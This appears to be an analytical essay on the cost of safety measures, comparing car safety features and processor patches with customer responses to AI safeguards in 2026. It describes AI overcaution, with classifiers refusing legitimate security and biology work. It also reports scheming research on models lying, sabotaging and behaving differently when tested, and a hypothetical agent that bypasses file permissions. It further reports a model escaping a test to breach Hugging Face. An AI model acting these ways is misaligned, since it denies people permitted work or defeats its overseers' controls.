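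A more basic limitation is that nearly all the studies measure refusals. Refusing may take unusually little training, because a model trained on much of the internet can already distinguish harmful requests fairly well. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to bring out effective refusals. Some test questions are also mild, such as one asking for the Spanish "f word", which Huang and colleagues count as harmful.

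There is much less evidence on deception and unauthorised action. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research describe a training method to reduce scheming, which is when a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another agenda. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of covert actions, such as lying and sabotage, by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations.

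These figures don't measure lost capability, and the safety gain they show may be smaller than it appears. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often recognised that they were being tested, and that the researchers showed this recognition reduced scheming. Tice and colleagues measure both safety and capability, but their models only chose between two written options. A model that picks the honest option in such a test may still cut corners during a long task with real tools.

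The alignment tax could be higher for preventing unauthorised actions than for refusals, because a limit on unauthorised actions can affect any step of ordinary work, while refusals affect only the requests a model turns down. Suppose a coding agent needs a file it has no permission to open. A careful agent stops and asks, while a careless one gets around the restriction and finishes first. The careless agent scores higher on a benchmark that counts finished tasks, and some customers may judge agents by the same measure.

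## How buyers of cars and computers responded to safety features

A customer who prefers a careless coding agent would be acting much like the drivers who asked dealers to remove their seat belts. People who notice a safety measure can decline to buy it, disable it or ask their government to get rid of it, and American drivers did all three between 1949 and 1974. They also paid extra for padded dashboards and later for air bags. The record of which drawbacks buyers accept for safety is longer for cars than for computers.

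### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

The carmaker Nash put seat belts in 40,000 of its cars in 1949. When it checked a year later, people had used only 1,000 of them. George Romney, who by 1957 ran Nash's successor, told Congress that customers had wanted the belts removed. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes how the industry came to treat this as proof that it could not overcome buyers' resistance to belts.

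Ford tried again with its 1956 models. It had compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar ones without them, and found about 60% less injury with belts. Every 1956 Ford came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional. Five belts in each of 1.5 million cars would have cost Ford more than $37 million, and it wasn't sure customers wanted them. But it raised its advertising budget by 30%, to nearly $22 million, and set aside a third of that to promote safety.

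By Ford's account, one buyer in seven ordered belts, although Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2%. More buyers, 45%, ordered padding. For comparison, 25% of buyers had ordered an automatic transmission in its first year and 6% had ordered tinted glass. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, told Congress that demand for belts had far exceeded expectations. The buckle makers were used to supplying about 50 a month, and Ford wanted 1,000 a day.

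Ford's safety campaign evidently didn't drive away large numbers of customers. Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8%. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, but sales across the industry fell by 26.6%.

It is harder to tell whether the campaign attracted any buyers. Ford had hardly changed its styling that year, while Chevrolet, GM's main brand, had restyled its cars, so holding its share was an achievement. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected. But in March Ford brought in new advertisements without the safety theme. Its share was around 27% in February and about 28.5% by the end of the model year, so the annual figure includes months when Ford was advertising speed and style again. In 1957, with no safety campaign, its share rose to 30.4%. The orders for belts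 and padding are better evidence than the market share, because those buyers paid for the safety features themselves.

#### How "safety doesn't sell" became the lesson

Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford in late December 1955, and about a month later Ford's management told its publicists to go back to promoting performance and styling. Ford executives blamed the change on falling sales. Others in the industry concluded from Ford's and Nash's experience that "safety doesn't sell", and that belief has lasted. The Henry Ford museum's caption for one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, correctly notes that selling safety did not increase car sales, although nothing else increased them in 1956 either.

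The consumer advocate Ralph Nader explained Ford's retreat differently. In Nader's account, which Ronan reports, a GM executive called Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and GM also appealed to Ford executives who had once worked for GM. GM supposedly feared that talk of crashes would make driving less appealing and hurt sales of all cars. If Nader was right, the pressure on Ford was hardly ordinary competition, since a rival wanted Ford to stop competing on safety.

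GM responded publicly to the campaign. It had said it would not offer seat belts, but by late autumn 1955 it had decided to sell them as an option. We would expect this if buyers pay for safety, because a company that advertises a safety feature would then force its rivals to match it.

Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing group, bought 39 brands of seat belt and found 26 unacceptable. Buckles broke, stitching tore and brackets ruptured. The failures included belts offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs, both GM brands. Buyers could see that a car had a belt but not whether it would hold, so competition spread belts faster than it spread belts that worked, as one would expect from Klein and Leffler's argument.

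Ronan blames Ford's retreat for a ten-year delay that caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That figure seems much too high, because it relies on Ford's estimate of what would happen if belts were in general use. A large minority of buyers would pay for a safer car, but most people did not wear belts even after the government required them in new cars. Only 12–15% wore them in the early 1970s, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). If the same share had worn them in the decade after 1956, Ford's figures would imply that the delay caused 24,000 to 30,000 deaths.

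### The ignition interlock

Because so many people left their seat belts unused, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars without automatic crash protection to have a seat-belt warning light and buzzer from January 1972. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind the seat.

From August 1973, such cars also had to have an interlock. The engine would not start until the people in the front seats had sat down and then fastened their belts or at least pulled them out. Requiring that order stopped drivers from leaving the belt permanently buckled.

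The interlock worked well at first. In a 1975 study by Robertson, 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with interlocks wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with buzzers. The share wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt was 48% in the 1974 cars and 7% in the 1973 cars. Part of this second difference may have come from the belt design, since the 1974 models joined the two belts into one piece and drivers no longer had to fasten them separately.

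The effect then faded. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports observations of belt use in 19 cities and interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. In February 1974, 64% of people in the front seats of these cars wore both belts, but by November only 41% did. One driver in three said someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% got around it at least sometimes, for example by buckling the belt behind their back.

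Of the drivers asked, 59% had an unfavourable general impression of the system and 36% a favourable one. The most common complaints among those who had disabled it or got around it were that belts were uncomfortable, inconvenient or unnecessary on short trips.

Most belts took about two seconds to fasten, according to Ronan, or less than an hour a year for someone who makes four trips a day. Comfort was a bigger problem than time. Only 31% of drivers called the shoulder belt comfortable, and those with the fewest complaints about comfort wore belts more than twice as often as those with the most. The interlock was also unreliable. One driver in five had experienced a fault, most often that the car would not start even with the belt fastened, and about half of these drivers still had the problem.

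Congress ended the seat belt interlock requirement after a year. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar at Yale, said in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) that members received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired. *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (Automotive Fleet, November 1974) reported that the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for a ban. The final law, enacted in October 1974, prohibited NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

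The replacement was a light and buzzer that lasted four to eight seconds and had almost no effect on belt use. In a test on rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with the eight-second reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without a reminder.

Congress banned the seat-belt interlock while it was still increasing belt use. In the last two months of 1974, half of the front-seat occupants of 1974 cars, which had the interlock, wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. Automotive Fleet later reported that belt use in the interlock models was still unusually high, although many owners had disconnected the system. A safety measure can therefore reduce deaths and still fail politically if enough people find it annoying.

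NHTSA had some warning of this. The Transportation Research Board describes a study the agency funded before it issued the rule, in which rental drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% with a buzzer and 56% with an interlock. The interlock therefore raised belt use only a little more than the buzzer did, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. The study probably overstated the buzzer's effect, since people seldom tamper with rented cars. A separate study of privately owned cars found no significant effect from buzzers.

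The interlock episode is some evidence against the view that buyers will accept inconvenience for safety. Belts mostly protect the person who wears them, and officials had often advised drivers to use them. Many drivers still judged the benefit to be smaller than the nuisance. Some were wrong about the benefit. In a 1978 survey, many people who rarely wore belts believed that belts were dangerous.

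### What buyers paid for air bags

An air bag protects drivers without their having to do anything. In the 1978 survey, Americans preferred such automatic protection by two to one over interlocks or laws that would force them to wear belts.

Air bags were still rare in the 1980s but spread quickly after 1990. In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, Mannering and Winston (1995) find that carmakers offered air bags because customers would pay for them, and that customers became more willing to pay as they heard about actual crashes from friends and the media. They conclude that the market generally worked efficiently and doubt that safety regulation adds much.

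In surveys, the share of consumers who said they would pay an extra $500 for an air bag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992 (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012, *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*).

Regulation helps explain why carmakers adopted air bags. From the 1990 model year, federal rules required every new car to have either a driver's air bag or seat belts that fastened automatically, and a 1991 law made air bags compulsory in all new cars by the 1996 and 1997 models. Chrysler announced in 1988 that it would put air bags in its whole range, and said that regulation was the main reason. Ford and GM moved more slowly, arguing that customers wouldn't pay for them. Buyers disliked automatic belts, which helps explain why carmakers chose air bags instead, but buyers' preferences don't explain why so many carmakers began to offer one or the other at the same time.

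#### Measuring the value of an air bag

Rohlfs and colleagues compared the prices of used cars of the same model from the years just before and just after it gained air bags. Air bags appeared first in expensive models, so simply comparing cars with and without them would be misleading. The price difference within a model shows what the air bag was worth to buyers, as long as little else about the car changed that year.

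In 1991, a driver's air bag added an estimated $2,000 to $8,000 to the price of a used car, in 2010 dollars. The premium then shrank by $300 to $1,100 a year.

The price of air bags can fall even as buyers become more enthusiastic about them. When air bags are scarce, only the keenest buyers get them, and the price reflects what those buyers will pay. As air bags become common, sellers have to lower the price to attract people who care less. Rohlfs and colleagues used the decline in price over the years to estimate how much different groups of buyers valued the protection.

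Economists express what people will pay to reduce their risk of death as the value of a statistical life. A driver's air bag reduced the driver's risk of death by about 20 in a million a year, so air bags would prevent about one death a year among 50,000 drivers. If each driver would pay $200 for a year's protection, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death.

Rohlfs and colleagues put this value between $6.6 million and $13.0 million for the median buyer, which means that buyer was willing to pay roughly $130 to $260 a year for the air bag. For a buyer a quarter of the way up from the least interested, the estimates run from minus $9.6 million to $2.9 million. A negative value means the buyer would rather have a car without an air bag.

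Buyers' distrust of air bags probably explains this. Experience with air bags had helped to sell them in the early 1990s, but in 1996 and 1997 news spread that they could harm young children and short drivers. In a 1997 survey, 26% of people said their view of air bags had become less favourable in the past three years, while about 19% said it had become more favourable. By the early 2000s, the premium on air bags had turned negative.

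Buyers may not have known how much protection they were getting. A passenger's air bag reduced the risk of death by only 4 in a million a year, but in 1991 buyers paid an estimated $5,000 to $8,000 extra for one. Even the lower figure, spread over ten years of driving, implies that they valued a life at $125 million. Either these early buyers greatly overestimated the benefit or the price estimate is too high. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are imprecise, especially for passenger air bags.

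Buyers may also have valued being able to drive faster in a protected car, if Winston's later evidence of offsetting behaviour is right. Even so, the air bag is the best evidence here that buyers will pay for safety, because many people paid a substantial price for a device whose main purpose was to keep them alive.

### Vehicle weight and harm to other people

Seat belts and air bags mainly protect the people inside the car. A heavier vehicle also protects its occupants but puts people in other vehicles at greater risk, so demand for heavier vehicles is a useful test of how buyers weigh harm to others.

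Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, studied police records of two-vehicle crashes in eight US states. When the other vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier, the chance that someone in the lighter one died rose by 47%. This was not just because reckless people drive heavy vehicles. If drivers of heavy vehicles tended to have worse crashes, collisions between two equally heavy vehicles should have been deadlier than collisions between two equally light ones, but they weren't. Being hit by a pickup truck, SUV or minivan was also more dangerous than being hit by a car of the same weight, though Anderson and Auffhammer couldn't rule out that more aggressive drivers choose such vehicles.

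In one version of the analysis, an extra 1,000 pounds lowers the chance of a death in the heavier vehicle by 0.10 percentage points and raises it in the other vehicle by almost exactly the same amount. In 100,000 such crashes, that means about 100 fewer with a death in the heavier vehicle and about 100 more with a death in the other one.

If both drivers in a crash have bought cars that are 1,000 pounds heavier, the effects of the extra weight cancel and neither driver is safer, but both have paid for more steel and fuel. Anderson and Auffhammer call this an "arms race". The drivers are in the same trap as the two AI companies that skip their safety tests, except that the drivers are buyers and compete by buying a safety feature.

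Liability doesn't correct the incentive to buy heavy vehicles. Their drivers are liable only if negligent, and few people could pay for a death. The US government valued a life at $5.8 million at the time, while only 7% of families had more than $1 million. Mandatory insurance covered little of the difference, since the minimum in 44 states was $25,000 or less for each injured person.

*Pounds That Kill*, the published version of the study (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014), puts the external cost at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of $0.97 per gallon of petrol.

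People buy large vehicles for many reasons besides safety, such as carrying loads. The average new vehicle lost more than 800 pounds between 1975 and 1980, when fuel was expensive and the first fuel-economy standards arrived, and had regained the weight by 2005. The popularity of heavy vehicles therefore suggests that the danger to strangers did little to deter buyers, but it doesn't prove that buyers knowingly endangered strangers to protect themselves.

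In newer vehicles, the trade-off between protecting the driver and endangering others depends on how heavy the vehicle already is. In *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year. Among cars below the average weight of 4,000 pounds, an extra 500 pounds meant 17 fewer deaths of their own drivers and no more than one extra death in the cars they hit. Among pickups above the average, an extra 500 pounds meant at most one fewer death of their own drivers and seven more deaths in the cars they hit.

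Someone who buys an extra-heavy pickup to be safe therefore endangers other people for almost no extra protection. Better information might help even if the buyer doesn't care about strangers, because it would correct the mistaken belief that the extra weight protects the family inside.

### Protections that slow computers down

A processor saves time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting on them early. In January 2018, researchers revealed flaws, which they named Spectre and Meltdown, that let a malicious program exploit this process to read data it should not have been able to access, such as passwords. Software companies released patches that limit the prediction or keep sensitive data out of its reach, and some made computers slower.

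A routine update took away some of the speed that owners had already paid for, so owners could not have allowed for the loss when they bought their machines.

The performance loss depended on the patch and on what the computer was doing. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) collected reported figures. One widely used patch reduced servers' performance by 5–10% on real work. Another, which keeps websites apart inside a browser, used 10–13% more memory. On a standard benchmark, the effect of a third ranged from a slight gain to a 31% loss. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) cites a 36% loss for a protection that covers only one variant of Spectre.

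Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018) found in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* that the fixes for these two processor flaws could slow supercomputers significantly, on both artificial tests and realistic work. They add that the slowdown was hard to avoid even on dedicated systems, where security matters less.

Who bears the risk of leaving a processor unpatched depends on who shares it. A cloud company may run several customers' programs on one chip, and without the patches one customer could spy on another, so the patches prevent harm to people other than the chip's owner. A scientist whose workstation runs only trusted programs faces a much smaller risk, and only to their own data.

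Linux, the operating system on most servers, lets an administrator turn off most of these protections with a single startup setting. There seem to be no good figures on how many do so. *A Systematic Evaluation* concluded in 2018 that the default patches were probably the best balance for most users, because those users faced little risk of attack and performance remained reasonable.

#### Ubuntu's decision in 2025

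In 2025, Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, decided to remove one set of Spectre protections from Intel's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. Removing them could improve performance by up to 20%, enough to shorten a six-hour calculation to five hours.

Canonical and Intel agreed that some of Ubuntu's protections against Spectre attacks "no longer offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff", according to a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025). The kernel, the core of the operating system, would keep its own defences against Spectre, and anyone who had modified it to remove them would see a warning. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes the blog, agreed with the decision to disable the other protections because Spectre attacks are hard to carry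 out and attackers have much easier ways into a system.

Some users already had the faster version before Ubuntu turned off the security protections for Intel graphics by default. According to PC Gamer, people could already turn the protections off themselves. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* reports that Intel's own prebuilt packages already left them out because of the slowdown.

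The two companies' decision to give up a protection for speed fits better with the view that some safety measures aren't worth the performance they take away than with the view that competition erodes safety. Once the kernel was protected, the second layer prevented little further harm but kept slowing its users' long calculations. The companies also explained the change publicly, and an outside expert agreed with it. The case would look quite different if they had removed the kernel's protections from shared servers, where customers depend on those protections and can't easily check that they are in place.

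### Inconvenience, visible benefit and who is protected

Sales of two safety options that Ford offered in 1956 suggest how much daily inconvenience matters to buyers. Padding cost $16 and adding belts cost only $9 more, but three or four times as many buyers ordered padding as ordered belts. The cost of fitting may explain part of the difference, because Ronan also puts the price of a pair of front belts at about $30 installed. But drivers also had to fasten belts on every trip, while padding took no effort once it was bought.

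Automatic seat belts failed for a similar reason. People feared being trapped in a burning car, so carmakers added a release latch, which drivers could easily use to disconnect the belt. GM attached one belt design to the door so that it would close around the driver, but people almost always unlatched it and used it like an ordinary belt.

Safety features that annoy drivers less can survive. Around 2000, Ford introduced a reminder that chimes and flashes on and off for up to five minutes if the driver is unbelted. The law didn't require it, and other carmakers soon planned their own versions. Early research found that it raised belt use by 7%, and nearly two-thirds of the occasional belt users whom NHTSA interviewed found such reminders acceptable. Conditions were also much easier than in 1974, because about three-quarters of Americans already wore belts, and people who always buckle up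 never hear the chime.

People are also more likely to accept a safety feature if they can see its benefit. In the 1950s, many believed that passengers were more likely to survive a crash if they were thrown clear of the car, although research at Cornell University showed that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of serious injury. A buyer with that belief would see a seat belt as a danger. Air bags had an advantage because a friend who had walked away from a crash was more convincing than a statistic. Processor patches don't produce such stories, because if nobody steals your passwords, you can't tell whether the patch stopped an attack or nobody attempted one. You may notice, however, that your computer is slower.

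The buyer of a safety feature may also not be the person it inconveniences. On some 2015 models, GM brought back a form of interlock that kept the driver from shifting into gear for 30 seconds unless the people in front had buckled up. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, GM sold it only to fleets. An employer has reason to want its workers to wear seat belts and doesn't have to sit through the delay itself.

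Protecting people outside the vehicle is harder to sell, but carmakers have sometimes done it. SUVs and pickups used to ride up over the front of a smaller car in a crash and miss the parts designed to absorb the impact. Carmakers lowered this risk from 2009 by lining up the front structures of these vehicles with those of cars, under a voluntary commitment that IIHS helped to arrange. In 2011–16, people in a car were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car, but in 2017–22 they were only 20% more likely to die. Stronger cars and more side air bags also contributed to the improvement.

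This counts somewhat against the view that competition erodes safety, because no law required the new design and most of the people it protected had not bought the vehicle. However, the carmakers acted together, so none of them had to fear that a rival would save money by doing nothing. Buyers also lost nothing they wanted and had little reason to notice the change. Carmakers did not make a similar change to weight, and the share of new pickups above 4,000 pounds rose from 91% to 97% over the same period.

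## What AI safeguards cost customers and how customers responded

AI safeguards can inconvenience careful users, as the seat belt interlock did. Alongside its Claude models, Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. Classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Since 2026, customers whose questions look risky may also get their answer from a weaker model, and some must prove their identity to avoid this.

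Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An improved version still raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That version also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 queries. The increase in computing costs was probably more serious, since it was more than double the 10% that Leike thought might put programmers off.

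The next version was much less of a burden. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it refused 0.05% of requests from real users and needed a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline classifier. That baseline was not the 2025 system, so the 23.7% overhead didn't necessarily fall by the same factor.

### Claude Fable 5

These classifiers had covered a narrow set of questions, mostly about biological weapons. Anthropic expanded them on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answered requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as apparent attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

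A small number of approved organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. At first, these were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers that already had access to an earlier Mythos model.

On average, Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that this figure counts whole sessions rather than single requests, which matters for long jobs. If each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of triggering a classifier, a 200-step job has an 18% chance of triggering a classifier at least once.

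The average also hides large differences between customers. If 3% of sessions were about biology or security and all of them fell back to the weaker model, the other 97% would have a fallback rate of only about 2% for the average to stay the same. The safeguards would then keep a virologist from using the stronger model at all, while most customers would barely notice them.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than at any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

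Fable at first blocked almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the broad safeguards gave everyone else the better model sooner and left biologists no worse off, because biologists would have had only the weaker model either way.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This helped people who asked about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't rely on Fable.

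### Lost access, bills and stored data

Customers had no access to Fable 5 from June 12 until July 1. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

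Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If so, the controls prevented little harm and burdened customers heavily, as Peltzman's view of officials would lead us to expect after a visible failure. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of its own model, although government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. In response to the report, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

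Customers also pay for some blocked requests. Anthropic charges for requests that a biology classifier stops before Fable has written anything, and for those blocked as suspected copying or as certain work on building frontier models, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its classifiers make the fewest mistakes in these categories. A blocked cybersecurity request is free unless the model has started to answer.

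Customers can trigger a block without typing anything risky, because the classifiers also check files and web search results that the model reads.

Business customers had to give up some privacy as well. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false positives. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent testers withheld their private test questions because of this retention policy. Refusals and fallbacks also kept testers from evaluating the model fully. The safeguards therefore made it harder for buyers to get independent information about the product.

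### What security professionals lost

Many of the complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related" (AndroGuider, *Cybersecurity Researchers Criticize Anthropic's Fable for Overly Strict Guardrails*, 2026). Another researcher complained that even asking for a code review set off the safeguards (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). In the same article, Suiche, of the security startup Tolmo, defended Anthropic's decision to start strict and relax the safeguards later.

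Varin Khera of SECStrike.ai told SecurityWeek that legitimate security questions triggered the safeguards far more often than the "roughly 5% false positive rate" Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's figure actually covered all fallbacks, justified or not, averaged over every kind of customer, so a security team could easily see a much higher rate. Anthropic now tells customers to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks, which is better evidence than any single complaint.

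In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. Bianco works for Cisco's security research group, Talos. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in persuading companies that a hosted AI model alone won't protect them. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* makes a similar complaint.

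Bianco's main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and switching delayed its response.

Slowing defenders can also harm people outside the company. A company that can't stop a break-in may lose its customers' data, and that harm must be subtracted from the harm to others that the safeguard prevents. Suppose a safeguard prevents 50 units of harm by blocking attackers and causes 20 by slowing defenders, a net reduction of 30. If attackers can do most of the same work with an open-weight model, the 50 might shrink to 10, and the safeguard would then cause more harm than it prevents.

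That possibility is becoming more realistic. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites a US developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Removing the Chinese model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Fable's safeguards may still matter for attacks that require a stronger model.

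### Complaints and actual switching

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for fewer restrictions, but applying can be burdensome. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to send Anthropic an identity document, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval.

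The engineer instead used open-weight models hosted in Europe, such as GLM 5.3, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the repair.

This engineer and Hugging Face both switched models because of a safeguard, which is stronger evidence than a complaint. However, both switched for a particular task, and neither account describes a customer giving up the original model altogether. When safeguards affect only a few kinds of work, a company may lose only that work. This limits the commercial damage to Anthropic but also means some of the riskiest requests move to models with fewer protections.

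Customers can also avoid many blocks without leaving Anthropic if they accept the less capable Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Most requests to these models don't cause a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Anthropic has responded to customers' concerns. At the start of September it released Fable 5.1 with new safeguards for businesses and a 75% cut in the price of reusing text the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By November it had expanded the programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

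Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An organisation that wants fewer safeguards has to complete paperwork but is not charged more. If Anthropic sold Mythos to anyone at a higher price, the difference would show how much customers would pay to avoid the safeguards, but selling it that way would defeat the safeguards' purpose.

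### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense objected to limits on its use of Claude. It was negotiating a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

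Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The designation became official in March 2026. Amodei argued that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026).

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation on March 26. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different statute (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

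In late August, Lin ruled for Anthropic again, finding that the government hadn't adequately justified the blacklisting, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. But a Pentagon official insisted on September 3 that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

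The Pentagon's rejection of the limits isn't surprising, because they would have ruled out uses it wanted to keep open and mainly protected people other than the buyer. But an ordinary customer would only have chosen another supplier, while the Pentagon also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost large partnerships with defence contractors. Those contractors may not have objected to the limits themselves, so their departure is weak evidence about what businesses want from AI.

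By contrast, more than a million consumers a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, by Anthropic's count, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Fortune attributes this to people who agreed with the company's moral stance.

This is some evidence against the view that nobody rewards a company for protecting strangers. But signing up for Claude costs little or nothing, whereas Ford's 1956 customers paid for their padding. A ban on autonomous weapons also takes nothing away from someone who uses Claude to write emails, and the dispute gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity. The count of new users doesn't show how many later subscribed, or how many would have accepted a slower or more expensive product.

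### Cheap Chinese models

Many US companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models, which often come with fewer restrictions. Price and flexibility explain more of this adoption than a desire to avoid American safeguards does.

The Republican chairmen of two House committees investigated the trend and, in a report published in November 2026, attributed adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. In July, they had also mentioned a wish to depend less on a few suppliers and referred to US models as expensive or restricted (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). Restrictions may therefore have contributed to adoption.

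Fable 5 costs far more than its Chinese competitors. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 on Fable 5, $15 on Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 on GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs. If safeguards had added the same proportion to Fable's price, Fable would have cost about $40 without them, still about 46 times DeepSeek's price.

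Companies that switched mainly cite lower costs. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the startup Lindy dropped Anthropic's tools altogether in favour of DeepSeek. DoorDash gives Kimi its "lower-level" coding work, and its chief technology officer praised the model's quality as well as its price.

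Safeguards are also unlikely to explain Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen models. The company was already using them for customer service in 2025, before Fable's safeguards existed, and a question about a late check-in is unlikely to trigger a filter for cyberattacks. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one of Airbnb's Qwen models now helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, while another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.

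Because Airbnb can download these models, it has been able to adapt them to its own needs and run them on servers in the United States.

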